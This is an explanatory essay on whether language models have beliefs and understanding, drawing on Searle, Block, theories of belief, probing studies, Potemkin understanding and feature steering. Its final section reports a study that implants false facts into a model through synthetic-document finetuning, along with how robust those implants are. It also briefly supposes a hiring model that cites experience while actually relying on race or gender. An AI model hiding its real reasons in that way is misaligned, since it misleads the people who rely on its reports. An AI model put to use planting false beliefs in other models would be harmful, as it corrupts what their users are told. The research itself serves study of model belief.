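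They point out that nobody starts from a theory of meaning when deciding whether people can mean things. We are far more certain that people can use "Paris" to talk about Paris than we are of any theory of how they do it. They also think that reactions to the octopus and the Chinese room should carry almost no weight. Hundreds of millions of people have used ChatGPT and taken it to understand them, while the octopus and the room are brief stories about imaginary systems that lack most of ChatGPT's abilities.

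This argument is least convincing as an answer to Searle. The people outside his room also think it understands them, and they are wrong if he is right. Some ELIZA users were sure that it understood them too. More such judgements don't help if they all rest on the output, because the two sides disagree about whether output is enough. Cappelen and Dever could reply that we judge other people by their output as well. But we also know that other people are made of similar material to us, a similarity Searle mentioned in the case of dogs.

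Cappelen and Dever have a stronger case on reference. Bender and Koller's octopus couldn't pick out a catapult from a row of objects, but Cappelen and Dever note that competent speakers often can't pick out the things they talk about either. A student may have completely false beliefs about the logician Kurt Gödel and still refer to him by name. Cappelen and Dever have never visited the Tianzi mountains in China, yet they can write about them. They favour **externalist** theories, on which a word's reference depends on its history and on the community that uses it, not only on what the speaker can recognise. ChatGPT learned its words from texts that people wrote about real things, so its words may refer to those things in the same way.

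However, Saul Kripke, who introduced the Gödel example, held that someone who picks up a name from others must intend to use it for the same thing as they do. If he is right, an externalist can't show that ChatGPT refers to anything without first establishing that ChatGPT has something like an intention. Also, a student who can't recognise Gödel can still recognise many other things, so her case doesn't show that a speaker could refer to things without being able to recognise any of them.

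### Agents with cameras and tools

Much of this debate concerned models that received and produced only text. Goldstein and Levinstein call the grounding objection fragile for this reason. Vision-language models process pictures and words together in one network, where a picture of a cat and the word "cat" can have similar representations. They also mention PaLM-E, a Google system that connects a language model to a robot arm. When a user asked for a bag of potato chips, the arm found the bag among other objects and picked it up. Bender and Koller said the octopus lacked this ability to pick out a referent from physical alternatives.

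How the camera is connected matters. If the harness runs a separate program that describes each picture in a sentence and passes only that sentence to the model, the model still gets only text, without any detail the description leaves out. A tester could show such an agent two cups, one with a hairline crack, and ask which is safe for hot tea. If the description is just "two white cups", the agent can only guess, however much information it has about cracks.

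For agents with tools, it is also better to ask about grounding one word at a time. An agent that looks after a server can list, open and change files and see the results, so it has about as much contact with files as a technician has. But it may have only other people's writing to go on for "hamburger" or "sore throat". The objection that the agent is cut off from the world therefore fails for "file" but still largely holds for the other two. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher whom Cappelen and Dever quote, thinks most of our knowledge comes from interacting with a physical world far richer than language can express. If so, an agent's gaps should show in tasks such as judging how full a cup can be before someone spills it.

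Tools also give a model a second source to check against what people tell it. A text-only model has no such source, so someone might object that it can't get beyond what it is told. Cappelen and Dever reply that a single source can be enough, since one report can correct another. A server agent doesn't need this defence, because it can check some reports directly. If the log records that a backup finished without errors, the agent can open the copy and count the tables.

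Searle's objection still applies after all these additions, because the robot he imagined already had a camera and motors. If premise 3 is true, and a running program is nothing more than syntax, then no extra equipment will give an agent understanding. But the objection is also compatible with any test result, so it gives no basis for predicting whether the agent will trust the log or open the copy to check.

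## Whether the right behaviour is enough

A tester who wants to know whether an agent believes that a backup is complete can judge by its answers and actions alone, or also examine the model's internal calculations. Examining them takes more work, and outsiders can do it only if the developer publishes the model's weights or gives them access. The choice depends partly on what a belief is and partly on what counts as good evidence of one. Doctors often recognise measles by its rash, though the disease itself is an infection. Similarly, behaviour might be excellent evidence of belief without being what belief is.

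### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes the test if the judge can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block objected that the test relies too much on the judge. The program ELIZA used a few simple tricks to fool people in short conversations, while a judge might reject an intelligent machine for its mechanical style.

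Block therefore considered a definition that doesn't mention a judge. On this definition, conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of messages, including ones that nobody sends. The usual objections to behaviourism don't refute it. Someone can pretend to be in pain when she isn't, but it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could keep up a perfect pretence of intelligence whatever anyone typed.

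Block then described a machine that would manage it:

1. Programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible.
2. The judge types a message. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with this message, picks one at random and types out its second message.
3. The judge types again. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three messages so far, picks one and types out its fourth.
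4. This continues until the hour is up.

Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. If so, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of processing that produces it, a view he called **psychologism**. He allowed that this processing could differ from ours. He thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals unintelligent because their minds worked differently.

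Even a small version of the table would be enormous. Suppose the judge uses only 1,000 different words and always types exactly 10 of them. That allows 1,000<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup>, different messages. The right reply can depend on everything the judge has typed so far. Even with only one stored reply for each case, the reply to the judge's *k*th message therefore needs this many entries:

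*(10<sup>30</sup>)<sup>k</sup> = 10<sup>30k</sup>*

The third reply alone needs 10<sup>90</sup> entries, whereas the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Most of the possible messages are nonsense, but the machine has to react sensibly to nonsense too, perhaps by asking what the judge means. Even if the judge typed only sensible messages, and only one in ten billion possible messages was sensible, the fourth reply would need 10<sup>80</sup> entries.

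Nobody could build Block's machine, but he only needed it to be conceivable, because a definition has to fit every conceivable case. If he is right that the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster, then intelligence isn't the capacity for sensible conversation. Slides for a philosophy course on MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) make a related distinction between having excellent evidence for a claim and the claim being true.

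Drew McDermott, who had complained about wishful mnemonics in 1976, examined Block's argument at length in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He reports a reply by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot. They hold that Turing never meant to define thinking, so a machine that can't exist doesn't count against using his test in practice.

The size of the table supports them up to a point. A model with a trillion stored numbers can't hold 10<sup>90</sup> replies, so if it converses sensibly about whatever a judge chooses, it must work out its replies from something far more compact. But this doesn't show that it has beliefs, or that having beliefs is only a matter of behaving in the right way. A model could also still pass a short test using stored answers, because the answers to a hundred known questions fit into a table with a hundred rows. A tester who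 wants to rule this out has to write new questions.

McDermott rejects Block's verdict. Suppose a program modelled a human mind, and an automatic procedure replaced more and more of its calculations with stored results until only a table was left. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should also credit the table, which is the same program made faster. A defender of Block could answer that any thinking took place while the procedure filled in the table, and that looking up a result doesn't repeat it.

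### Three theories of belief

Theories of belief disagree about Block's machine, and about what a tester should look for in an agent.

**Interpretationism** is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them gives the best explanation of its behaviour. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended versions of it. Dennett required the ascription to explain more than treating the system as a physical object or an artefact would, which excludes thermometers.

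**Dispositionalism** identifies a belief with a pattern of dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes a narrow version, which leaves out dispositions to have conscious experiences, from a wide version, which includes them. Stalnaker's paired definitions of belief and desire are narrow, while Schwitzgebel's account is wide.

**Representationalism** is the view that a belief is an inner state that represents something and plays the right causal role. A woman can believe, hope or fear that her train is late. On this view, all three attitudes involve the same representation, which counts as a belief if it guides her conclusions and actions in the way beliefs do.

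| Theory | Evidence that an agent believes the backup is complete | Block's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Ascribing the belief, along with suitable goals, explains the agent's behaviour better than treating it as an artefact does | Arguably a believer until the hour is up |
| Narrow dispositionalism | The agent responds as the backup profile implies in a large share of varied cases | Has only the verbal dispositions |
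| Wide dispositionalism | The agent does this and also tends to have the right experiences | At best a borderline believer, if it has no experiences |
| Representationalism | An inner state stands for the complete backup, and combines with other states to produce answers and actions | Probably not a believer, because it stores whole conversations and has no separate state for each fact |

Schwitzgebel points out that anyone who thinks only behaviour matters has to accept that even a solid piece of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted like a person who believes this. He doesn't think such a piece of wood is physically possible.

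### What representations explain

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that psychologists have found regularities in belief that a dispositionalist can describe but not explain. For example, in a card-sorting experiment of the 1950s, people who had to make a pile of spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people who had to make a pile of "non-diamonds and non-hearts", although both instructions pick out the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say the second group did worse because its belief about the task has a more complicated structure, with two negations to work through. They think a dispositionalist can only record that the second group tends to be slower.

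In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a boring task that involved turning knobs. They then paid each person either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it had been fun. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable. The standard explanation is that $20 was a good reason to lie but $1 was not, so the people paid $1 believed they had lied for almost nothing, which clashed with their belief that they were good people. They removed the clash by coming to believe that the task had been fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take this as evidence that beliefs are real inner states that change according to laws.

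Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue that a disposition can't cause anything on its own. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and a tendency to fetch an umbrella leads to action only when some mental event triggers it. The obvious candidate for that event is the activation of a stored representation. They think little of dispositionalism remains if representations play this role.

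Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also have an explanation for in-between cases. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. They suggest that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict each other as long as nothing brings them together.

In *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), a blog post about a seminar with Block and Mandelbaum, Schwitzgebel allows that people may come to have their dispositions by manipulating representations. But he thinks cognitive science is too unsettled for us to tie belief to one kind of internal structure. He says he would abandon dispositionalism if researchers ever found the structure that constitutes a particular belief.

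Schwitzgebel focuses on dispositions mainly because they are what we care about when we ascribe beliefs. He imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who are equally disposed to avoid, mock and recoil from plaid dungarees, although the inner workings of Jordan's mind are unusual. If people said that Trina "believes" they are hideous while Jordan merely "schmelieves" it, they would soon want a third word for what the two have in common. He thinks the third word would be the most useful, and that "believe" already means the same thing, or should.

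In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel (2023) also argues that representationalists can't say which beliefs a person has stored. An excerpt, *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), gives the example of Cynthia, who believes there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end, and she can't have stored each of these beliefs separately.

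A representationalist can reply that Cynthia stores a few core beliefs and that the others follow quickly from them. But people don't already believe everything they could quickly work out. Someone may know that a number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3. She can then quickly conclude that 112 isn't divisible by 3, but she probably didn't believe this until she did the sum.

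Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments could show which beliefs a person has stored, because retrieving a stored belief usually takes less time than inferring a new one. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate this difference from the time it takes to process the words.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right that a dispositional profile doesn't explain itself, but explaining how human beliefs work is different from saying what any believer must be like. A pendulum that lengthens in the heat explains why an old clock runs slow in summer, but a watch keeps time without one. On either theory, software testers have reason to study the mechanism, because it can help predict what the agent will do in untried situations.

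### Whether a believer has to be conscious

On Schwitzgebel's account, experiences such as surprise and inner speech make up one of the three parts of a belief's profile. A system with no experiences would lack that part, so it could be at best an in-between believer, even if it matched the rest. He includes experience because we want to know what our friends think and feel as well as what they will do. Suppose a man always calls plaid dungarees hideous and never wears them, but is secretly delighted whenever he sees a pair. Few people would say without qualification that he believes they are hideous.

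This example shows that having the wrong experiences can count against having a belief. It is less clear that having no experiences does, and Schwitzgebel admits that people would probably disagree about a being that behaved like a believer but felt nothing.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the consciousness requirement and say that most theories of belief do too. They argue that if advanced aliens made contact, we could know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel could reply that we would know only that the aliens had belief*. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also reject the theory that desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, because they can conceive of someone who acts purely out of duty and takes no pleasure in it.

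Schwitzgebel doesn't insist on his requirement. He has no strong objection to a purely behavioural account and suspects that treating consciousness as central to belief may soon look old-fashioned.

### Reading a model's internal states

A language model processes text in many successive stages, called layers. For each word or piece of a word, it calculates a long list of numbers, called **activations**, and updates the list at each layer. Activations change with the text, unlike the model's weights.

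A **probe** is a small classifier that learns to read a piece of information from the activations. In the backup example, an engineer could build one as follows:

1. She runs the model on thousands of logs, some of complete backups and some of incomplete ones, and records the activations at one layer.
2. She trains the probe on most of these recordings. The simplest kind of probe calculates a score, *w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b*, where the *h*s are activations. Training adjusts the *w*s and *b* so that the score is positive for complete backups and negative for incomplete ones.
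3. She tests the probe on the remaining recordings. The probe receives only the activations and never the log. If it does much better than chance, the activations carry information about whether the backup is complete.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. A geologist may be able to tell from the mud on a walker's boots which valley she came through, but the walker doesn't use the mud to find her way. A complicated probe may also compute the answer itself from other information in the activations.

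To find out whether the model uses the information, the engineer can leave the log as it is, shift the activations until the probe reads "incomplete", and let the model continue. If the agent then keeps the original files when it would otherwise have deleted them, the state she changed probably helps guide what it does. She should also check that an equally large change in a random direction does not have the same effect, and that her original change does not affect unrelated answers.

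The experiment with the board game Othello that Freire and colleagues cite used both methods. In work published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, later called Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to produce legal moves almost every time. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the researchers then used probes to identify from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

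Li and colleagues also checked whether the model was just repeating memorised games. They chose one of Othello's four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. On games with that opening, the model's preferred move was illegal only about 0.02 percent of the time. They then altered the model's activations so that the probe read a piece as the opposite colour, and the model's moves changed to fit the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

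Simple weighted-sum probes had done badly at recovering the state of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that such probes worked well when trained to detect whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, because the researcher may have looked for it in the wrong form.

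Othello-GPT shows that training on prediction alone can give a model an internal representation that it uses. Because Othello-GPT was a small model in a very simple world, this result doesn't show that a larger model represents any particular fact. It also doesn't show that Othello-GPT wanted anything, since it was trained to predict the next move, not to win.

### Conditions for a belief-like state

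Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what else an internal state needs before it makes sense to compare it to a belief. They look for a state that marks a sentence as true or false, perhaps with some level of confidence, and they set four conditions:

- **Accuracy.** The marks are mostly right about things the model has had a chance to learn.
- **Coherence.** The marks fit together. If the model marks "the copy is complete" as true, it marks "the copy is not complete" as false.
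- **Uniformity.** The model marks truth in the same way across different subjects, such as backups and rivers.
- **Use.** The marks help to determine what the model outputs.

A state can meet each condition to different degrees, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. High accuracy alone isn't enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes trained on plain statements could do badly on statements containing "not". Such a probe has probably detected something that often goes with truth rather than truth itself.

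Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require internal representations of truth. They recommend looking inside a language model because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes work badly on it. For example, a person who would rather receive a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. A model can't collect the dollar, and its training encourages it to give answers that people like. But researchers can read every activation in the model, alter any of them, and restart it from exactly the same state.

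They also give a practical reason. If a company uses a model to interview job candidates, the model might base its recommendations on race or gender while citing experience as the reason. Comparing its answers might reveal the bias, but wouldn't show which information produced a particular recommendation.

Part of their case has weakened since they wrote it. They said that language models don't plan over the long term and have no robust ways of changing the world. An agent that edits files and runs commands gives a tester far more behaviour to study than a chatbot does. Looking inside the agent is still useful when its words are unreliable or when the same action fits several explanations, as with the agent that deletes the original files.

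### The argument from training history

Some critics think that knowing how developers train a language model is enough to show that it has no mental states. In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which string words together according to probabilities, without any reference to meaning. A simple version of the argument goes like this:

1. Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next word.
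2. The model's humanlike outputs are therefore only predictions of words.
3. The model therefore has no beliefs or other mental states.

Step 1 is no longer true of most models in use. After training a model on prediction, developers usually train it further to produce outputs that people or other programs rate highly. Developers also often reward coding agents for writing programs that pass tests.

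Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1 anyway. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the inference confuses what a system's training aims at with how the system achieves it. Natural selection favours whatever leads to more descendants, yet people keep track of many truths, in part because doing so helped their ancestors survive. Similarly, Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, but it kept track of the board.

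Grzankowski and colleagues call this kind of argument the **etiological strategy**, from the Greek word for cause, because it offers another explanation for behaviour that people would otherwise attribute to a mind. They accept that it can weaken the case for mental states but deny that it is decisive, and they say it tends to beg the question. Explaining a system's behaviour as prediction rules out beliefs only if the system couldn't become good at prediction by forming beliefs, which is the point in dispute.

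On some theories, a model's training history even counts in favour of mental representation. Goldstein and Levinstein examine five conditions that philosophers have proposed for an internal state to represent the world:

- It carries information about the world.
- It affects what the system does.
- It takes part in recognisable patterns of reasoning.
- Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents.
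- It arose through a process of selection.

They argue that language models meet all five, and that training counts as the process of selection.

The argument from training history is more convincing when used against particular pieces of evidence. If a model outputs "I feel lonely", its training on human writing explains the words whether or not it feels anything. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore recommend more caution about consciousness than about states such as knowledge, belief and desire, which people can understand in less demanding terms. For those states, they would accept ordinary judgements about a model's behaviour unless there is a specific reason to reject them. This is a reasonable starting point, but only testing will show whether there is such a reason.

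### Whether agents already qualify

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that, on almost every theory they consider, language model agents can have beliefs and desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated village that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each villager was an agent with a written description of its job, relationships and goals, and a file of sentences about what it had observed. The harness selected the important sentences and prompted a language model to draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day.

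One villager's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The villager invited others, asked what they would like to do and adjusted its plans to suit them. An interpretationist could say that the goal of holding a party explains these conversations better than anything else. A dispositionalist could say that the villager tended to act in ways that would bring about the party, given what it had observed.

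Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent's belief consists in having a suitable sentence in its file. The harness makes such sentences affect what the agent does, so a representationalist could accept this too. But the suggestion faces the problem of Cynthia's beer. If a villager's file contains the sentence "The party starts at five", the villager presumably also believes that the party starts after four, though the file contains no such sentence. Whether the villager has this further belief depends on how the language model uses the file.

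Calling the file a memory doesn't settle the question either, for the reason McDermott gives in his complaint about names. The answer depends on whether the agents act on the sentences. Park and colleagues found that only five of the twelve villagers who received an invitation came to the party. Of the other seven, three gave reasons why they couldn't come, and four had expressed interest but made no plans to go. On Stalnaker's definition, this is evidence that those four didn't want to attend, even if they had told the host otherwise.

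Smallville ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so its missing guests are poor evidence about today's agents. But they show why meeting a theory's conditions in general isn't enough to establish a particular belief or desire. Goldstein's later paper with Levinstein is more cautious and leaves open whether agents behave stably enough to have beliefs and desires.

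## Testing for belief and understanding

Most tests of language models use the same reasoning as the case of the missing party guests: if a system doesn't do what a mental term implies, the term probably doesn't fit. Grzankowski and colleagues give a similar example of a student who does well in her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance when other teachers set the questions. The tutor then has reason to suspect that the student cheated or had memorised the answers. Applied to a language model, the argument runs as follows:

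1. If a model has a capacity, it should succeed at every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the capacity, which no longer best explains its successes elsewhere.

Grzankowski and colleagues call this the **robustness strategy**. They accept that it can count against applying a mental term to a system, but point out that a system can have a capacity without showing it.

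### Telling a mask from an absence

Linguists distinguish competence, the knowledge that enables someone to do a task, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who garbles a sentence when tired still knows the grammar. Language models face different obstacles to performance. Many have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", largely because they don't receive letters. Software first cuts the text into tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model receives a number for each. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore compare the mistake to a failure of perception. Someone who miscounts the stripes on a distant zebra may still be good at counting.

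If that is right, step 2 of the argument is wrong, because the task requires access to the letters as well as the ability to count. A tester can provide that access by typing the letters with spaces between them, so that each letter becomes a separate token.

How far a failure should lower her confidence depends on how likely it was in any case:

*odds after the failure = odds before × P(failure if it has the capacity) ÷ P(failure if it lacks it)*

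Suppose a model that can count would still miscount letters in "strawberry" 80 percent of the time because it processes text as tokens rather than individual letters, while a model that can't count would fail 90 percent of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model can count by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, which hardly changes them. With the letters spaced out, a model that can count might fail only 5 percent of the time. If a model that can't count still fails 90 percent of the time, a failure multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06.

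An explanation that excuses a model's failure should also make other predictions that can be tested. If a model miscounts the "r"s in a word because it processes text as tokens rather than letters, spacing out the letters should help, and the model should count the words in a list more reliably than the letters in a word. If neither is true, the tester should find another explanation or accept that the model can't count reliably. She also has to avoid helping too much. If she numbered each "r", a right answer would show only that the model can read the last number.

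The wording of a test can also hide an ability that a model has. Earlier research had suggested that even capable models have trouble acknowledging a user's belief when it is false. For example, if a user says she believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks whether she believes this, the model might correct her geography instead of saying yes. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* describes tests of nine models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With some of these, the weakness shrank a great deal or disappeared, so anyone who had tried only one wording could have wrongly concluded that a model lacked the ability.

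People also fail predictably at things they know. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues note that early or small language models often gave the same answer. Nobody concludes that these people don't know the story, because they answer correctly when asked directly who built the Ark. A model should get the same benefit of the doubt if it also does well when the distraction is removed.

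### Defining a concept and using it

A person who can explain that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables usually understands what a haiku is. Exams rely on this inference, which works because people misunderstand things in a few regular ways. A student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will give the wrong definition and also write faulty haiku. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the inference also works for language models.

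They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let *c* be the correct interpretation. A **keystone** is a smallest set of questions *S* that meets this condition:

*If a human interpretation f agrees with c on every question in S, then f agrees with c everywhere.*

The condition covers only interpretations that people might have. A model might match *c* on all of *S* and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this **potemkin understanding**, after the villages that were only façades. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether it rhymed, GPT-4o answered correctly that it didn't.

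For their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models to define each concept and treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models then had to use the concept in three ways:

- **Classifying.** The model decided whether an example was a true instance of the concept. The examples included recent competition poems, cases written by economics PhD students and Reddit posts labelled by behavioural scientists.
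- **Generating.** The model produced an example that met certain constraints, such as a game in which only one player has a strictly dominant strategy.
- **Editing.** The model changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by supplying the missing part of a haiku.

The models' definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. The table gives their failure rates at using concepts that they had defined correctly.

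| Task | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying (1 = guessing) | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generating | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Editing | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on the classification task so that random guessing, which is right half the time, would score 1. The models' average of 0.55 therefore means that they misclassified about 27 percent of the examples, not 55 percent. That is still a high rate for systems that had just given the right definition.

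Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether the models' misunderstandings were consistent. They asked a model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked it, in a separate query, which of the two its output was. On the same doubled scale, disagreement averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.03 for GPT-o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. They conclude that the models' grasp of concepts is often incoherent. That conclusion fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, which scored only 0.04 for incoherence but failed about as many of the tasks as the others. R1's mistakes may have been consistent.

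A final procedure needed no human graders. A model that answered a standard test question correctly had to write related questions, answer them and then grade its own answers. One model correctly identified second cousins, then asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins", but disagreed with that answer when grading it. The disagreement rate across models was 0.62, again on a scale where guessing scores 1. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But a model can make grading mistakes unrelated to the concept, so the figure is a lower bound only if every disagreement comes from a misunderstanding.

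Mancoridis and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that a correct definition is too little evidence of understanding, since a teacher would also want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times. However, they found that models that had also classified several examples correctly did only modestly better on further examples. The second objection is that people might fail these tasks too. Mancoridis and colleagues answer with examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they don't give people's scores on the same tasks. Without those scores, it is unclear how unusual a 27 percent error rate is, since a student may also define iambic pentameter correctly and still misjudge whether a line fits it.

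Some of the models' failures may also hide understanding. Rhyme and metre depend on sounds, which tokens convey only indirectly. But the models also failed at game theory, which doesn't depend on sounds.

All seven models date from before mid-2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Mancoridis and colleagues published their data, however, so anyone can run the same test on a newer model. Their result also supports listing the dispositions a mental term implies before testing for them. "Understands what a sonnet is" implies dispositions to define, recognise, write and correct sonnets, and in these models the ability to define one was a poor guide to the other three.

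### Signs of understanding inside a model

Philosophers often describe understanding as seeing how things connect. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for such connections in a model's internal activity and arrange them in three tiers:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects the many ways in which one thing can appear, such as a bridge's name, a description of it and a photograph.
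- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into particular facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- **Principled understanding** replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact procedure that produces them all.

Their main example of the first tier comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a second network to break the model's activations into millions of patterns, called features. One feature became active when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or text about it, whether the text named the bridge, described it as "the colored bridge in SF", or was in another language. The feature reached its highest levels only for this bridge, so it probably did not represent bridges or landmarks in general.

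The researchers then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model's answer was that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, whereas at normal settings its answer was that it had no physical form. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature helps cause the model's output rather than merely correlating with it. The experiment is less informative about ordinary use, because the feature never reaches ten times its normal maximum by itself.

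Evidence for the third tier includes an effect called **grokking**. For a long time, a network seems only to memorise its training examples. Then it suddenly begins to do well on new ones, while its internal organisation becomes simpler. In clock arithmetic, for instance, a network could store the answer to every sum separately, or it could find one method that works for all of them. The method lets it store less and do new sums.

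According to Beckmann and Queloz, memorised passages, word statistics and rough shortcuts remain in the same network as more general procedures. Different ones may handle different requests, so a model may not always use its best method. This could explain potemkin understanding. A model could define a sonnet using the many definitions in its training text, but rely on a cruder method to judge whether a given poem is a sonnet. To test this, a researcher would have to find the mechanism behind each response. Finding a feature for sonnets wouldn't be enough, since even a reliable feature doesn't guarantee that the model can write a sonnet.

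### Implanting a false fact

A model's true statements are hard to study as beliefs, because it may have learned them from thousands of sources. A false fact that researchers implant is easier to trace. If a model starts setting ovens to 450°F for cakes, the number must come from the implant, because ordinary recipes use 350°F.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with published weights. The facts fell into four groups:

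- **Events after the model's training data ended**, for example that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.
- **Earlier events**, for example that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- **Subtle falsehoods**, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane.
- **Egregious falsehoods**, for example that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when in fact it weakens with the square.

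For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it was true. These paragraphs dealt with awkward consequences, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity followed a different law.

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting the facts. In **prompting**, they put the fact in the model's instructions. They had another model write 20 sets of instructions, each meant to be as persuasive as possible, and used the one that worked best. In **mechanistic editing**, they changed the model's weights directly to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F. In **synthetic document finetuning**, they had a model write 40,000 documents that treated the fact as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They put a marker at the start of each document, then trained Llama further on these documents and 40,000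 ordinary web pages. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated answers.

#### The three tests

Slocum and colleagues wanted to measure what they call belief depth, and they tested for three properties.

**Generality** is whether the model uses the fact when nobody asks about it. To test this for the cake fact, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so the budget estimate should change if the model takes the fact to be true.

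**Robustness** is whether the model sticks to the false fact under scrutiny. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the false fact. They also had another model argue against the fact for four turns and point out contradictions.

**Internal representation** is whether the implanted fact is represented inside the model like its other knowledge. Researchers trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones on general topics, then applied it to the implanted fact and the truth it replaced. In a stricter version with a smaller model, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts and trained probes specifically to tell the false ones from the true ones.

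| | Prompting | Mechanistic editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | High, except for egregious facts | Low | High, except for some uses of egregious facts |
| Robustness | Falls sharply under pressure | Low | High, except for many egregious facts |
| General truth probe | Usually reads the false fact as true | Reads it as true less often | Usually reads the false fact as true |
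| Stricter probe | Detects most false facts | Detects most false facts | Misses all facts about later events and three of five about earlier ones |

The document-trained models often argued back in the debates, citing details from the invented world. Longer reasoning didn't correct the answers either. Slocum and colleagues repeated the open questions with Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length before it answers, encouraging it to look for contradictions and allowing up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. It sometimes mentioned that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

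The results for prompting show why testers should use behavioural tests as well as a probe. The general probe classified the prompted facts as true and the original facts as false, so a tester who used only the probe would have concluded that the model believed the prompted facts. But the model often gave them up as soon as someone challenged them.

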